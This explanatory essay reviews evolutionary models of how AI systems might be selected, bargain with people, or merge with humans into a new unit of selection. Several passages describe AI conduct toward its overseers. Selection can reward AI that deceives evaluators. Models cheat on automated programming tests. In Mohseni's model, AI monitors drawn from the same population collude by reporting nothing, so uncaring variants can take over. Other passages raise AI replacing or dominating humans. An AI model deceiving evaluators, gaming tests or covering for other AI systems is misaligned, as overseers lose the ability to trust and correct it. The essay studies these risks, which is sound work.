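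Nobody has data to set the main quantities, such as how often shocks of this kind occur, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered plausible. They assumed that AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured enough help for human survival in only 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal earnings raised the figure to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival, but they show how much difference rewards can make.

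### Faster evolution towards the wrong behaviour

Slow selection might not matter if AI systems could improve themselves. In the comparison described earlier, Lo and Zhao call selection alone *Darwinian* evolution, selection with inherited learning *Lamarckian* evolution, and the version with search *agent-directed* evolution. In agent-directed evolution, an evaluator picks the best of the variants that a lineage tries.

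In Lo and Zhao's example, where the best behaviour changed from 0.4 to 0.6, each addition made adaptation faster, but that order is not guaranteed. Learning is faster than selection in the long run only if it closes enough of the remaining gap in each generation. In this example it had to close more than 7.8%, and Lo and Zhao used 10%.

Searching more variants always speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns. Going from one variant per generation to ten cut the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9. If no single variant can close more than half the gap, searching more cannot speed up progress beyond a certain limit.

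All this assumes that the evaluator's target is the right behaviour. Suppose its target is 0.7 when the right value is 0.6. A lineage that starts at 0.4 reaches 0.6 after about ten generations with learning alone, and after about three with one variant per generation. After that, its real performance gets worse while its score keeps improving. More searching shortens the period in which the two improve together, because the evaluator uses the same wrong target to choose among all the variants.

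Selection would be slow to correct the mistake. In this example, a correct lineage that starts as one in 10,000 would need roughly 400 generations to become as common as the mistaken one. If the evaluator's target were 0.65, it would need about 1,700 generations, because a smaller error puts the mistaken lineage at less of a disadvantage.

### AI that designs its own successors

An AI system can design a completely different successor, so gradual movement towards a target describes this process poorly. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead represents possible systems as an endlessly branching tree. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power to give the systems, but they don't control variation, because each system designs the next ones along its branch.

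In this model, a lineage's long-run success depends on how good its systems are at designing successors. Suppose people let system A leave three successors, but every later system in its line leaves only one. System B and all its descendants leave two each. After ten generations, A's line has 3 members and B's has 1,024. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

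Fitness does not necessarily rise over time, because every system on a branch might design worse successors. Harris proves that fitness does approach the highest level any system can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy's descendants stay the same, which prevents a good design from being lost.

High fitness is good for people only if the systems they choose to copy are actually the most useful. If deceiving evaluators adds to the fitness a system gets from its ability, selection favours both ability and deception. For example, an evaluator who can't tell ability from deception will prefer a system with 8 points from ability and 4 from deception to an honest one with 9 points from ability.

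Harris suggests reducing this risk by basing reproduction on objective tests, such as a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. That would remove the advantage of charming the evaluator. But models already cheat on automated programming tests, so an objective test helps only if it is hard to pass without doing the task. A narrow test could also miss most of what people care about.

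One advantage of Harris's model over Lo and Zhao's is that it allows for the kind of large, directed changes that engineers and AI systems make. But the people in it only allocate computing power. They don't prosper, decline or lose interest in checking, so the model cannot show whether the human and AI populations would survive together.

### When AI no longer needs people

Other models include people's welfare. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates people and AI that meet each other's needs under varying amounts of governance. Moderate governance led to stable coexistence, while too little or too much could lead to problems such as domination by one side or stunted development. The model's equations describe people and AI only in aggregate, so they don't show whether helpful AI systems would lose out to less helpful rivals.

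*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the relationship between people and AI as a bargain over resources. If people need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, an AI that does not care about them will agree to leave them that much only if it would otherwise lose more than a tenth of its output, either because it needs their work or because they can damage it. Once an AI needs nothing from people and they cannot seriously harm it, it will leave them that much only if it cares about them.

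Even an AI that needs people may leave them with less than they had before. If it has most of the bargaining power, it only has to offer them enough to keep them working, or as much as they would have without a deal. Being needed therefore protects people less than it seems to, which is consistent with Lo and Zhao's answer to Butler.

Mohseni also considers competition between AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Variants that leave nothing for people take over if

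$$\sigma q < x$$

where $x$ is the share of resources that caring variants leave to people, $q$ is the chance that monitors detect an uncaring variant, and $\sigma$ is the share of its resources they then take away. This is much like Lo and Zhao's condition for rewards. In both cases, the difference in how people treat good and bad systems has to cover the cost of being good. But there are no shocks in Mohseni's model, so caring cannot survive as insurance when penalties fall short.

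The condition is harder to maintain if AI systems do the monitoring. Suppose caring variants leave 20% of their resources to people, and monitors detect 80% of uncaring variants and take half of their resources. Uncaring variants then lose 40% on average, so they would soon die out while they are rare. But if the monitors come from the same AI population and the uncaring ones report nothing, detection gets worse as uncaring variants spread. Once they make up more than half of the population, their expected loss falls below 20% and they take over. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. A company that used copies of a model to check other copies would not meet this recommendation.

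## Could people and AI become a single unit of selection?

The models of help and bargaining treat people and AI as separate populations. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed that they might not stay separate. If a person and an AI system came to reproduce together, selection would act on the pair. Something similar has happened several times in the history of life, and those cases show fairly clearly what conditions it requires.

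### How two microbes became one cell

In a *major transition in individuality*, things that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger individual, and selection acts on that individual as a whole. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some solitary insects gave rise to colonies with a queen.

The eukaryotic cell, found in animals, plants and fungi, is the most useful example because its two ancestors were unrelated. One microbe, an archaeon, engulfed a bacterium or was invaded by it. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. They have lost most of their genes and cannot live alone. A mitochondrion normally reaches the next generation only when the cell around it reproduces, so anything that kills the cell ends both lineages.

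Biologists have trouble explaining how such a partnership starts. Reproducing as a unit is a complicated ability of the kind that usually evolves by natural selection, but selection cannot act on pairs until they vary, reproduce and have offspring that resemble them. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that the environment can supply these properties at first, a process he calls *ecological scaffolding*.

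He gives the example of bacteria in a pond where only the surface has enough oxygen. They can stay at the surface by forming a mat around a reed. Each mat grows from one cell and eventually sinks under its own weight, and a cell from another mat then colonises the empty reed. The bacteria cannot reproduce as a group, but the gaps between reeds keep the mats distinct, and each new mat resembles the one its founder came from. Mats that last longer send out more founders, so selection begins to act on mats as well as on cells.

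### An experiment with red and green bacteria

Rainey also reports an experiment on communities of two bacterial strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Sixty communities began with equal numbers of each strain, which made them look yellow. Every 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 communities and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and started a new community from each sample.

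In one version, the researchers chose the 30 communities at random. Green cells grew slightly faster, and after 35 rounds they had taken over every community. In the other, the researchers chose the communities closest to an even mix, and both colours survived.

Luck in sampling helps explain how this worked. Suppose growth multiplies the ratio of green to red cells by 1.2 in each round. A community that starts with 50 cells of each colour ends the round 54.5% green. But a sample of 100 cells from an even mix typically has about five too many or too few green cells. A community that starts with 45 green cells and 55 red ones ends the round 49.5% green, so the researchers are likely to choose it. Without this selection in each round, green would reach 99.8% after 35 rounds.

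The experiment is good evidence that an outside rule can make selection act on communities, even when selection among the cells favours a different result. But the researchers supplied the wells, copied the communities and set the standard for success. The communities did not evolve their own way to keep an even mix.

Rainey expects that they eventually would. If only one in ten new communities closely resembled its parent, a mutant red cell that interacted with green cells in a way that raised this to one in two would give its communities five times as many yellow offspring. Those communities would soon replace the others. In a mathematical model that Rainey cites, such interactions did evolve, and offspring continued to resemble their parents after the outside rule was removed. So the step that matters most for a lasting merger has support from theory, but not from this experiment.

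### A child who inherits the parents' AI

For people and AI, the scaffold could be a law. Rainey imagines a society that requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Each device would adapt to its user, so the pairs of person and AI would vary. Children would inherit both their parents' genes and a version of their parents' AI, without the AI having to enter anyone's genes. If some pairs had more children than others because of the AI, selection would act on the pairs.

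The law would do less than the researchers did in the experiment. It would provide heredity but would not determine which pairs reproduced, so this could be natural selection.

An AI that could spread only through its user's children would benefit from that user's reproduction, as mitochondria benefit from their host's, but not necessarily from the user's welfare. For example, an AI that talked people out of using contraception would spread this way even if those people did not want children.

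Rainey raises some practical problems with children inheriting AI from their parents. Mitochondria usually come from one parent, which limits conflict between different lines, and by analogy a child might do better with one parent's AI than with a mixture of both. Governments or religious groups could also tamper with what children inherit, to make whole families serve their aims.

He calls such transitions "imminently realizable", which may be true of the law but not of its evolutionary effects. The bacteria went through 35 rounds of selection in 70 days, but 35 human generations would take about 900 to 1,000 years, and a government would have to enforce the law for much of that time. *Cognition spaces* (2026) also suggests that pairs of people and AI could become a unit of selection, but only over long periods.

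The argument also seems far too broad. Parents can leave their children a hammer, and hammers have long affected human survival. Rainey acknowledges the similarity, but answers that AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, so people and AI could become dependent on each other much faster. This is a reason to expect faster change, but it does not explain why a family and its AI would be an individual when a family and its hammer are not, since Lewontin's conditions do not require the inherited thing to learn.

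### One AI system for everyone

In a later opinion article, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg describe an AI that does not reproduce. It is spread across the world's networks, learns from people and coordinates what they do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they compare the combination of people and AI to a eukaryotic cell. People would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information. The institute lists early signs, such as AI's influence on who people marry and which jobs they get, and people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions.

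These are signs of coevolution in the loose sense. They don't establish a new unit of selection, because a single system shared by everyone has no competitors and doesn't reproduce.

There could be several units if different societies adopted different systems. Bownds (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the article, takes it to suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between hybrids of culture and AI. But societies rarely reproduce. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, draws on a distinction between succeeding by lasting longer, by growing and by reproducing. An aspen that spreads across a hillside grows without reproducing, and so does an empire that conquers its neighbours. Complex adaptations depend mainly on reproduction, because many offspring give selection many variants to act on. A society would not produce offspring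 societies by spreading its AI around the world.

Nejad Kourki also points out that dependence is not enough to make a group a unit of selection. People in modern societies could hardly survive without one another's work, yet that does not make a society reproduce as a unit.

### When does a tool become part of an individual?

Rainey (2026) accepts much of this in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He describes a shared AI system as "persistence without descent" and says today's large language models broadly fit the description. Such a system could change which people have children, but it would not by itself create a new individual.

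The paper's main subject is an *autogenic* transition, in which one lineage produces a new component and later reproduces together with it. AI would be such a component because people made it, whereas the eukaryotic cell formed from two existing lineages. Rainey warns that people could overlook this kind of transition because the new component would at first look like an ordinary tool.

His test is whether the component becomes part of what parents pass to offspring, so that the combination varies, reproduces and is inherited as a whole. A duplicated gene changes an organism but remains part of the same individual. A beaver's dam may outlast the beaver, but it is part of the environment. In transmissible cancers, which occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells spread from one animal to another and have become separate lineages that live at their hosts' expense.

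AI could pass the test if AI systems became independent lineages and then formed lasting partnerships with people, or if families passed AI to their children from the start, as in the 2023 proposal. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict either outcome.

Language is a hard case for this test. Children usually learn their parents' language, cannot develop normally without one, and may do better or worse in life depending on which one they speak. Yet Rainey counts language among the influences on human evolution that do not create a new individual. If that is right, reliably inheriting AI from parents cannot be enough to make people and AI a new individual either.

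The eukaryotic cell suggests a stricter requirement, which Nejad Kourki also emphasises, that the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently. A mitochondrion normally cannot leave its host's line of descent, whereas a language can spread to people whose parents never spoke it. For an AI to become part of a new individual in this stricter sense, it would have to stop spreading except through its user's children, and people would have to become unable to reproduce without it. AI companies have a strong incentive to keep their models spreading more widely than that, because they make money by copying a good model for as many customers as possible.

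If a merger did happen, people might not be in charge. The archaeon gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which controls most of what the cell does, while the bacterium became the mitochondria, which supply its power. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondria's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg, however, told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many past transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. Even so, a more stable whole is not necessarily better for its members, because selection acting on the whole can favour an arrangement they would not have chosen.

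### Merger or replacement?

Müller and colleagues, who warn about AI that evolves outside human control, also use the theory of major transitions, but they expect something closer to a takeover by AI. One of them, Eörs Szathmáry, introduced the theory with John Maynard Smith in a 1995 book. He told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that without action, evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans".

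Szathmáry's idea of a major transition is broader than Rainey's. It includes changes in how living things store and transmit information, such as the switch from RNA to DNA, and these don't require a merger. Müller and colleagues see similar trends in AI, where systems are becoming larger and more complex, new training methods reorganise how they process information, and teams of agents make it harder to say what counts as one AI.

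In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Brooks objects that these things also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. This seems right, especially about teamwork. Wolves hunt in packs without becoming parts of a larger organism, and a team of agents that disbands after a task leaves no offspring teams. Brooks would count either a lasting symbiosis between people and machines or a new realm of intelligent life as a major transition.

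AI can replace people only if it can keep reproducing without them, while a merger in the strict sense requires that it cannot. Open models make a merger less likely, but they do not make replacement inevitable, because people still run the computers and decide which models to copy.

### Do today's partnerships meet the requirements?

The table applies the requirements for a new unit of selection to three possible candidates.

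| Candidate | Are there many distinct units? | Do they reproduce as units? | Do offspring inherit the combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person and a personal AI | Partly. Memories and settings differ, but many users share the same weights | No. People have children, and companies copy models | Weakly, through shared devices and accounts |
| Humanity and a global AI system | No | No | No |
| A business and its AI agents | Yes | Rarely | Possibly, if the agents carry the firm's routines |

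A person paired with a personal AI is the closest match to Rainey's original proposal. He notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and information, and that children with new devices often get their parents' subscriptions. But a child can switch to another assistant, and a company can replace the model behind all its assistants overnight.

Even a strong effect on births would matter little if few children kept their parents' AI. Suppose half of all couples use assistant A, half use assistant B, and A's users have 10% more children. If every child keeps the parents' assistant, A's share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If instead only one child in ten keeps it, and advertising leads 60% of the others to choose B, A's share falls to 41.2%.

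People and AI can become much more closely connected without becoming a unit of selection. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) describes five levels of connection. At the lowest, people could stop using the AI without changing their mental habits. At the highest, a person and an AI would jointly maintain and revise memories of events, and use them across many kinds of thinking. Shi thinks AI now commonly organises information while people keep control of their goals, but finds no established case of the highest level. Even if one appeared, the person and the AI would share a mind of some kind but would not reproduce together.

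Businesses may be the most likely candidates for new units that reproduce. They are distinct and compete, but most do not regularly produce new businesses like themselves. Schönfeldt attributes this to the expense of training people and transferring a firm's structure (*A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*). AI agents could greatly reduce that expense. A firm whose agents held its knowledge and routines could copy the agents, hire new staff and start a second firm that worked in much the same way. Firms that did this more successfully would become more common.

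For a firm to reproduce, the new firms it creates would have to be able to found others themselves, and differences between them would have to carry over to the firms they found. Opening branches would not be enough. A restaurant chain already copies its menus and manuals, but head office usually decides where to open the next restaurant, so the chain is growing more than reproducing.

Even then, the human and artificial parts would not reproduce together. The new firm would inherit its AI agents from the old one but recruit its people from outside, and those people's children would not belong to the firm. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. That could change working life within a few years, long before it had any effect on human heredity.
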